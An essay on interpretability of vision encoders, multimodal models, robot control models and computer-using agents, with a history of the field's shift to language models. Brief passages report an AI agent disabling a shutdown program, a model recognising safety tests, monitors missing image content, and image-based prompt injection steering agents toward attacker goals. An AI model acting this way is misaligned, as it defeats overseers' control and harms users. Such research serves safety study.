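Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found much less sharing. They trained SAEs on the outputs of four models that relate pictures to text, including CLIP, using 600,000 activations from captioned photographs. They scored each dictionary entry by

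(average strength on images) / (average strength on images + average strength on text)

An entry that responds equally to text and images scores 0.5. Most entries scored close to 0 or 1, meaning they were active almost exclusively on one or the other.

Many of the image entries nevertheless had partners among the text entries. Partners pointed in similar directions, and the image entry tended to be active on a photograph when the text entry was active on its caption. The two kinds of entry seem to carry related meanings but activate separately. A monitor on the text entry for "weapon" might therefore miss a photograph of a gun, even if a related image entry was active.

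This is compatible with Anthropic's result because the models differ. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and their outputs occupy separate regions even after the networks are trained to match them. Claude 3 Sonnet processes pictures and text in the same layers. Anyone building a monitor should therefore test it on pictures before trusting it.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained five SAEs, each with 4,096 entries, on the same model from different random starting points. On a scale where 1 means identical dictionaries, the average match was 0.16. For the 512 entries that accounted for about 99% of all activation, it was 0.92. Common concepts such as "red" appeared in all five SAEs, while rarer ones such as yaks appeared in only some. This is a problem for safety work because what an auditor hopes to find in a picture may well be rare.

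### Where pictures turn into language

The most direct test of whether interpretability tools built for language models work on images comes from Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, whose authors include Joseph and Nanda. They connected CLIP's vision transformer to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, and froze the weights of both. They trained only the adapter between the two models, a single linear layer, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images.

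Freezing the language model prevents its features from changing to accommodate pictures, so SAEs that other researchers had already trained on its text activations still describe it correctly. The model can use a picture only through features it already had.

The team measured three things at every layer. The first was the SAE's average error on the 256 vectors that represent a picture:

error = average of ‖v − SAE(v)‖²

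where v is one of those vectors and SAE(v) is the reconstruction. They also counted what fraction of the dictionary was active, because a picture that activates far more features than text does probably doesn't fit the dictionary. They used 5,000 examples for these two measurements and compared the results with text that contained the same information as the picture.

For the third measurement, they took the three most active features for each of 1,000 pictures, leaving out features that are active on almost anything. They asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether any of the three features' descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. They needed this check because the SAE could reconstruct the vectors well for reasons unrelated to what the picture shows.

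All three measurements levelled off around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the SAEs reconstructed the picture's vectors poorly, and the active features seldom matched its content. In later layers, features learned from text matched the picture's content without adjustment.

Schwettmann and others had earlier found something similar in a different language model. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that they identified neurons that convert visual signals into textual concepts. The reader who compared vision work to fusion plants was therefore largely right about late layers. But a monitor that works on text at layer 5 could miss the same content in a picture, and its results on text wouldn't reveal the problem.

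Developers usually train the language model on pictures too, which might limit the result by moving the transition earlier or creating features that no text SAE contains. Venhoff and colleagues leave that case to future work. Feng and colleagues' text SAE still worked on a model trained this way, which is encouraging, but other language models may behave differently, as the Llama model that Kravets and colleagues tested did.

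One match among three features is also a lenient standard. It shows that the language model represents something in the picture, such as a kitchen, but perhaps not the detail that makes the scene dangerous, such as a pan on fire. The combined model also wasn't especially good with pictures. On a test of recognizing whether a given object is present, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 87% for a stronger model of similar design.

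### What the encoder loses

Some errors in multimodal models start in the vision encoder, before the language model receives any input. In his talk *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman reports that these encoders place geometrically different shapes in the same region of activation space. When he and his colleagues asked current models to count the sides of abstract shapes, accuracy was close to zero.

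The encoder may not be the only cause of the failure. In their paper, the researchers also labelled the sides of irregular shapes in the picture and asked GPT-4o to refer to the labels as it counted, which raised its accuracy from 7% to 93%. The encoder evidently passed on enough for the model to use the labels, so the original failure came partly from how the system used the picture. An experiment on the output alone couldn't have shown how much each part contributed.

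Still, an ordinary test revealed the problem. Anyone can draw a heptagon and ask the system how many sides it has. Studying the encoder becomes worthwhile if it predicts failures that nobody thought to test. For example, researchers could search an encoder's activations for pairs of different objects that it represents almost identically, predict that the whole system will confuse them, and check with new photographs. That would be the kind of objective test that Nanda's team asks for.

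People can also use language to label the encoder's parts. Joseph describes a method by Gandelsman and others that looks for short texts whose CLIP vectors best account for the output of each attention head in CLIP's vision transformer. This gives the head an English description, such as a colour or a location, without anyone looking through its pictures. The method relies on CLIP's training with captions. An encoder trained only on pictures, such as DINOv2, first needs an extra network to translate its activations into CLIP's, and the labels then inherit CLIP's biases.

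Automatic descriptions of visual features can fail in simpler ways. Joseph and her collaborators showed GPT-4o pictures of frogs with a heat map over the part that activated a neuron. The neuron responded to the leaves, but GPT-4o kept describing the frogs. When they covered the frogs, GPT-4o often had too little context to interpret the rest. Text-based methods mostly cover simple concepts, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, and it is unclear whether they extend to abstract ones such as physical laws.

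Researchers can instead intervene on the encoder directly. Joseph gave a vision transformer a picture of a cat and a dog, and found that replacing the output of one attention head in a late layer could switch the network's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border Collie". The head collected information from the patches that showed the cat's face and ears. No tool for a language model could have found this cause, since the network contains no language model. Joseph lists as an open problem whether the head does the same for other pictures of cats and dogs.

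### Robots

Vision-language-action models extend the usual design to robots, taking a camera picture and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputting movements. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, consists of two vision encoders, an adapter and the language model Llama 2. It outputs movements as tokens that replace rarely used words in Llama 2's vocabulary. One of its encoders is a version of DINOv2, larger than the one Fel and colleagues studied and trained further on robot data. So at least one vision transformer that interpretability researchers have studied for its own sake is closely related to one used to control robots.

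Tools for language models also work on the language part of these systems. In 2025, Lu and others trained linear probes on OpenVLA's hidden layers while it moved objects in a simulator. At most layers, the probes identified facts about the objects, such as where a bowl was, and about the robot's current action with over 90% accuracy. The researchers expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such order.

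Steering can show that the information a probe finds affects what a model does. Häon and others (2025) looked for neurons in OpenVLA and in a second robot model, π0, whose output weights pointed towards related words, such as words for speed or height. Strengthening these neurons, with no further training, changed how the robot moved in simulation and on a physical arm. The models had learned to output movements but had kept usable concepts from their training on text, which gives some support to people who prefer to develop methods on language models.

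Robots' mistakes often seem to depend on the camera. Fei and others tested several robot models in 2025 by changing one aspect of a simulated task at a time. Moderate changes, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position, reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction made little difference, and further experiments indicated that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether.

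If a robot largely ignores its instructions, studying how it represents them will explain little of what it does. Researchers need to find out which visual cues the robot depends on and why those cues stop working when the camera moves. Fel and colleagues' concepts for shadows, perspective lines and changes in texture would be natural candidates. Fei's experiments don't show whether these cues are responsible for the failure, or whether the fault lies in the encoder or in how later layers use its output. To find out, researchers could move the camera, restore the encoder's original activations, and see whether the robot succeeds again. If it doesn't, they can repeat the experiment with later layers.

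### Agents that use a computer

Agents that operate a computer are easier to compare with language models, because they can often receive the same screen as an image or as text. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, can give an agent a screenshot, a text list of the buttons and other elements on the screen, or both, so researchers can run the same task once with only the screenshot and once with only the text. If an agent deletes a file against instructions both times, the cause probably lies in how it handles its task. If it does so only with the screenshot, it may have misread the screen.

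Researchers have mostly studied these agents from outside, through their outputs and written reasoning. Nanda's team was able to work out why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown program by reading what the model wrote, but that agent was working with text. Written reasoning would be less help when an agent clicks the wrong button, because the agent may have written a sensible plan for the button it meant to click.

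Images can also carry instructions or small alterations that change what an agent does. Wu and others tested this with 200 tasks on simulated websites, where altered images got agents to pursue an attacker's goal in up to 67% of attempts. The agents used leading models from 2024, so this rate is weak evidence of how often current ones would fail.

A developer defending against attacks through images could use both language-model and vision interpretability. An agent that follows an instruction because it appeared in a picture is wrong about whose instructions to obey, and it could make the same mistake with an email. The late layers of the language model are a sensible place to look for that problem. But if an image has been altered too slightly for a person to notice, the encoder may pass on a clear representation of something that isn't in the picture. The language model then has nothing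 suspicious to detect, so explaining the error means explaining the encoder. Gorton and Lewis's work on superposition in image classifiers is directly about such errors.

### Which questions still need vision research

Questions about what a system is trying to do are mostly questions about language. The language part of the model plans, deceives a user or recognises a test after the encoder has processed the picture. Researchers could check this fairly easily. Anthropic derived its direction for "this is a test" from two written prompts, so researchers could give the same model tests through screenshots and see whether subtracting that direction has the same effect. If it does, that part of Joseph's case for urgency mostly disappears. If it doesn't, audits that use only text miss something developers should know about.

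Even some questions about producing pictures reduce in this way. According to the survey, researchers found that concepts such as artistic style were spread across many layers of the part of an image generator that makes the picture, but they could locate those concepts in the part that reads the prompt. Someone who wants to stop a generator from imitating a painter may do better to start there.

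Questions about how a scene becomes a representation can't be reduced to questions that don't involve vision. They include which differences an encoder discards, why moving the camera or slightly altering the picture changes its output so much, and how it represents things that have no ordinary name. Joseph's list of open problems includes several more, such as how video models represent time and whether CLIP has circuits for simple visual reasoning. The question about CLIP is worth asking only where the encoder does the reasoning, since in a chatbot the language model may do it instead.

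Most of these questions matter more for robots than for chatbots, and they concern the encoders that developers use. InceptionV1 is a poor substitute for those encoders because it has no attention and was not trained to match images with captions. Studying the encoders themselves is practical partly because developers reuse them. CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, or versions of them, supply the vision for many systems, so an explanation of one encoder could help with every system that uses it, provided the explanation still holds after each developer's further training. The encoders are also comparatively small. OpenVLA's two have about 600 million parameters in total, compared with roughly 7 billion in its language model.

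## How the field's priorities were actually set

Few alignment researchers study the image encoders inside robots and agents. This may be because researchers weighed vision against language and decided that language mattered more. Or a few influential people may have changed jobs, and others may have followed them to where the models, money, software and teaching were.

Dates help separate these explanations, because whatever caused the move to language models must have come before it. Distill, an online journal of interactive machine learning articles, published the circuits work on InceptionV1 from March 2020 to April 2021. Olah and a new team published their first paper on circuits in language models only eight months later, in December 2021.

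### The founding of Anthropic

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left with some colleagues to help found Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that the founders made interpretability central to the company and "crucially, focused it on LLM's" (large language models). They chose language deliberately, but Amodei doesn't say what they expected more work on images to achieve, or whether anyone argued for it. He was also writing four years later, as the head of a company that sells a language model, and he admits that his personal experience colours his account.

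The team's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021), gives reasons from the time. Language models were coming into wide use, and even their developers kept discovering new behaviours, some of them harmful, years after training. The paper adds that the Distill project had tried to reverse engineer image models, but nobody had a comparable project for language models.

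The first reason is about importance and the second is about neglect. Language was the more neglected area in 2021, but most of the field has since moved to it, so vision is now more neglected. Anyone who found the second reason persuasive then should now give it some weight in favour of vision, even if they still consider importance decisive.

The new project also had an early success. The team studied simplified transformers with at most two layers, which had attention heads but no ordinary neurons. They found pairs of heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Maria Keller" and much later reaches the word "Maria" again, these heads help the model predict "Keller".

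1. In the first layer, one head gives each word information about the word before it, so "Keller" carries the information that it followed "Maria".
2. In the second layer, another head looks for a word that followed "Maria" and finds "Keller".
3. That head makes "Keller" more likely as the next word.

The team called the second kind of head an induction head. It depends on the first head's output, so induction heads appeared only in models with at least two layers.

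Ordinary neurons were much harder to understand than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues had expected to study neurons as the Distill project had in image models, but they struggled even to guess what most neurons did. They say they focused on attention heads because they made more progress there early on. Returning to images must have been less tempting when that progress came from a component InceptionV1 doesn't have rather than from the neurons that most resembled the earlier work.

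### An argument about size

Olah explained his reasons for joining Anthropic in a long podcast interview in 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. His main argument was about large models in general:

1. Developers will almost certainly keep building larger models.
2. Large models fail in ways that small ones don't. Some of the largest language models gave false answers to questions that they could answer correctly in other contexts. Nobody could study this in small models, which struggled to say anything coherent.
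3. Safety researchers who don't help to train a new model get to study it late. Olah put the delay at six months to a year for people elsewhere in the same company, and up to three years for academics.
4. Some safety researchers should therefore work closely with the people who train the largest models.

He illustrated the argument with rough numbers. One lab might spend 5% of its effort on safety and another 50%, and research on the largest models might be 20 times as effective. If the second lab alone did that research, it would do 10 × 20 = 200 times as much for safety as a lab of the same size. Most of the difference comes from the factor of 20, which was a guess. Olah said his belief in a large factor like this mattered most to him.

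The argument doesn't require the models to process text. Its second step involves language because the largest models of the day were language models and the failures Olah had noticed were theirs. His own example of research that had needed access to the newest models was the CLIP study he had worked on at OpenAI, which examined an image network.

That study is also a reason to doubt that he left images because the work had stopped producing results. About 5% of the last layer of CLIP's image network turned out to be about geography, which Olah said he would never have guessed. The study also led to a testable prediction that if some neurons respond to written words, a label in the picture might change the network's answer. CLIP did identify an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. Olah thought people were overestimating this as a safety problem, but he valued it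 as a sign that the researchers had understood something real.

Curiosity does not explain the change very well either. In the same interview, Olah described InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads as "beautiful". One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, each suppresses the other, and a later neuron responds to either. He thought that anyone who looked carefully inside a neural network would probably discover something new. Someone with that attitude could happily have kept studying images, although transformers offered even more that nobody had seen.

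He mentioned recurring patterns in circuits, larger structures and progress on language models among the directions that might have especially high impact. This brief remark is the closest he came to ranking language above vision in the surviving record of his reasoning from that year.

### The 2021 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's 2021 call shows no sign of funders pushing researchers towards language. Olah wrote its section on interpretability and invited work on either vision or language models. His long-term goal was to completely reverse engineer any modern network, such as an image classifier or a language model. InceptionV1 was by far the closest to that goal, with about 30% of its neurons explained, but he said another model would do just as well as a milestone. He would also accept a network designed to be easier to understand, as long as it performed equally well and was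 no harder to train.

The main weakness he named was that circuit research might not scale to large models. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. Even if researchers could simplify all of GPT-3 by a factor of 50, as they had the curve circuits, it would still be 70,000 times the size of the original curve circuit. He used a language model only to illustrate size, and an equally large image model would raise the same problem.

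His best evidence that interpretability could help with safety came from images too. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP that responded to pregnancy, mental health, disability, religion and other traits, and some of these affected the network's answers in worrying ways. For instance, a neuron for Asian culture made the caption "I feel pressured" more likely. Most research on bias had looked only at race and gender, so this was a small example of finding a problem nobody had been looking for.

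But the future successes he imagined mostly concerned language. In one, researchers discover that a few families of neurons explain most of a large language model. In another, they find that 0.1% of a model handles social reasoning, so they know to look there if the model ever tries to mislead them. These examples suggest that he was worried about language models, but he didn't tell people in them to stop working on images.

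The free software of the time was also better for work on images. Olah pointed applicants to online notebooks for reproducing the circuit work on vision models, and to OpenAI's code for studying CLIP. OpenAI also ran Microscope, a public website showing what activates each neuron in several image networks. The notebooks weren't easy to find, and one reader searched for longer than expected, then left directions for others. But a newcomer to language models had even less to work with. So neither this call nor a shortage of software for images can have started the move.

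### Money and tools after the move

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had very different priorities. It planned to give $40 million for technical safety research and described 21 research areas in five groups. One group was about finding weaknesses in language models or in systems that contain them, and another was about sophisticated misbehaviour in language models. A third, on making models transparent, had seven areas. Four of the seven summaries mention language models, including the one on toy models, which were meant to capture what makes leading language models hard to understand. The other three, on practical applications, better ways to find features, and benchmarks, don't specify a kind of data, so a vision project might have fitted there.

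In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, another funder, called for research on deception, a topic that leaves little room for work on image classifiers. We know from these calls what funders asked for, but not how they divided the money. Still, the calls would clearly have encouraged applicants to choose language models. Most researchers had already switched to language models by then, so the calls probably helped keep them there.

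Software changed in a similar way. Anthropic's team had built Garcon, an internal tool for examining the activations and weights of models of any size, which Elhage and colleagues call crucial to their analysis. They also relied on an internal website where they could edit a text and watch the activations change. Outsiders had neither tool, and when Nanda left Anthropic, he found the public ones so frustrating that he wrote TransformerLens, borrowing many of its ideas from Garcon. Many newcomers have since used it to learn the field.

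Nanda also wrote much of what new researchers read, including *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which he intended as a standard reference for mechanistic interpretability, with a focus on transformer language models. He has mentored many junior researchers through a training programme called MATS. A student who used his software, read his glossary and applied to work with him could end up studying language models without ever having decided against images. Nanda did publish a list of open questions about image models in 2023, but people tend to work on what they have the tools and teachers for.

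Vision researchers had meanwhile lost their main venue when Distill stopped publishing new articles in 2021. In the 2021 interview, Olah had called circuit research "a pretty niche thing" and directed newcomers to Distill and an online chat group connected with it. Anthropic's team publishes its work on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it explains that it would previously have submitted such articles to Distill. That website is about transformers, and nobody created a similar one for InceptionV1.

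Joseph and her collaborators tried to close the gap in software with Prisma, a toolkit that gives researchers access to more than 75 vision and video transformers and more than 80 trained SAEs. In their 2025 paper, they attribute slow progress in vision partly to the lack of accessible software and of trained models such as SAEs. This explanation is plausible, and Joseph knows the obstacles first-hand, but people who build a tool naturally believe that its absence mattered. The missing software was probably both a cause and an effect of the lack of interest, because researchers also write software for the models they already want to study.

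| Possible cause | Around 2021 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about large models | already favoured language | stronger |
| Where influential people worked | several had just founded a company around large models | mostly at companies that train language models |
| Access to models | much better inside the companies that trained them | open models available for both images and text |
| Public software | better for image models | better for language models |
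| Open Philanthropy's calls | open to either | mostly worded for language models |

Only the first three causes favoured language before the move. They are also hard to separate, because Anthropic's founders started the company partly out of concern about large models, and starting it gave them access to such models.

### How a few early choices can tip a field

Newcomers often choose what the people around them already study, and this alone can make a field lopsided. Suppose one person works on images and one on text, and each newcomer copies a randomly chosen member of the field. After many newcomers, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one side has more than 90% of the people, even though neither was the better choice. If ten people had started on each side, such an uneven split would be extremely unlikely.

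Real newcomers also listen to arguments, so this doesn't show that the move to language was an accident. But the field was so small that a few people's decisions mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) still described it as "a small field", though a quickly growing one. If Olah had joined a company that trained image generators in 2021, some of the tools, articles and students that followed would probably have been about images.

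### Whose priorities?

Any account of the field's priorities depends on what counts as "the field". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in 2024 that "mechanistic interpretability" names a community as well as a kind of research. Language researchers had studied the internals of their models for years before a separate community with close ties to AI alignment formed alongside them and popularized the term.

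Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic knew about the older work. Researchers had written so much about BERT, including its attention heads, that people called the subject "Bertology". The team distinguished their own work by its goal of explaining a model's computation from input to output, while most of the earlier papers described what attention heads attend to. When they wrote that language models had no project comparable to Distill's, they meant one with that goal.

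Interpretability's move from vision to language therefore took place mainly within one community. Many vision researchers kept studying images, and many language researchers had never worked on them. Joseph described a gap between the vision researchers at Meta and the people who write on alignment forums. If the two groups rarely read each other's work, alignment researchers may underestimate how much vision work exists, and vision researchers may never learn which of their results would be useful for safety.

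Nobody seems to have published a count of interpretability papers, workshops or mentors by kind of data. The 2025 *Shallow Review*, a survey of technical AI safety, estimates how many people work on each research agenda, but it sorts interpretability mostly by method, so its estimates don't show how many people study images. Nanda's 2025 count of a couple of hundred people can't be divided that way either. Someone could easily make a rough count by recording which kinds of model are studied in papers from a few workshops each year, then doing the same for projects in training programmes. Comparing the two would show whether newcomers concentrate on language even more than their teachers do.

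### Did anyone compare the two?

In 2021, one alignment researcher explicitly compared vision models with large language models in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to Olah's call. The researcher was "somewhat more excited" about large language models, because the same approach would probably work on them and their problems were more likely to resemble those of future systems. But transformers brought their own complications, and the core difficulties seemed extremely similar in both kinds of model, so people new to the field might do better to stay close to the existing vision work.

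The respondent even suggested that they finish the work on curve detectors. In a preliminary experiment, separate from the comparison on drawn curves, Cammarata and colleagues had switched off a set of curve neurons in InceptionV1, which lowered its accuracy by 3.3%. Replacing the neurons with their hand-written version recovered about half of the loss. The respondent warned that the sample was small enough for the result to be noise, and wanted a replacement that worked at least as well as the original. There were obvious improvements to try, such as handling colour, which the hand-written version ignored. The respondent would also have let people replace a neuron with any efficient program, rather than requiring them to set individual weights.

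This was good advice, and it differed for experts and beginners, as a real comparison should. But it was only a few sentences long, and the respondent called the whole response off-the-cuff and claimed no expertise in interpretability.

The respondent also worried about moving to larger models too soon. As models grow, their clearest parts may become easier to understand while their most confusing parts become harder, and researchers could mistake the gains on the clear parts for progress on the confusing ones. Olah was more hopeful, telling 80,000 Hours that features often get crisper as models improve. Zimmermann and colleagues' later tests of image networks are evidence against that hope, at least for single units. Vision work could therefore help answer a question that mattered to the decision to move to language models, but the answer came after most people had moved.

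Others had argued for studying language models before Anthropic published anything. *Transformer Circuits*, a post that introduced the team's first paper to alignment researchers, praised it as the most exciting progress since the original circuit work. Its author was especially glad that the progress was in language models, having previously urged the field to focus on them. Some people would probably have pressed for this focus even if Anthropic's founders hadn't chosen it.

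A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes an attempt by Anthropic's team to understand small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The neurons seemed inscrutable even in networks with one hidden layer. The problem was harder than the team had expected, and they eventually turned to language models, which led to a paper.

Here researchers did choose text after a disappointing result with images, but the comparison wasn't fair. The digit networks were tiny, and the note contrasts the failure with the successes on InceptionV1, a much more sophisticated image network. The team thought superposition might be the cause, or that small models might be peculiar. The episode is a better argument against studying very small networks than against studying images.

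In 2023 Nanda judged that extra effort should go to language, and a year later Wentworth complained that the field had made a mistake. Both views were more deliberate, but they came after the field had moved, and neither rested on an experiment. Nobody seems to have given two similar teams the same question and the same amount of time, one with an image model and one with a language model, and compared what they learned. Anthropic's founders may have discussed the choice at length in private, but others who followed them had no published discussion to read.

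### Right for the wrong reasons

The history above is a reason not to trust the field's consensus very much. If a hundred people study language models because they learned from the same few teachers, their agreement is little more evidence than the teachers' own judgement. The field may still have made the right choice, even without comparing the alternatives.

The teachers' judgement has held up fairly well. In 2021 Olah expected large models to fail in ways that nobody could study in small ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests in 2025, which was a problem of this kind. This supports the second step of his argument, and with it the decision to have people ready to study such models.

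The larger number of discoveries about language models is weaker evidence. Suppose 200 people study language models and make 40 useful discoveries, while 10 people study images and make two. Language research has produced 20 times as much, but the two fields have been equally productive per person, and even that doesn't settle which one the next person should study.

The argument about access has changed more than the argument about danger. In 2021, researchers outside the large companies could expect to study models that were years out of date. They still can't download the weights of most leading chatbots, but they can download the image encoders that some robots use, or close versions of them. Olah's point about delay is therefore now a reason for university researchers to study image encoders, provided they are asking how a robot sees rather than what it plans.
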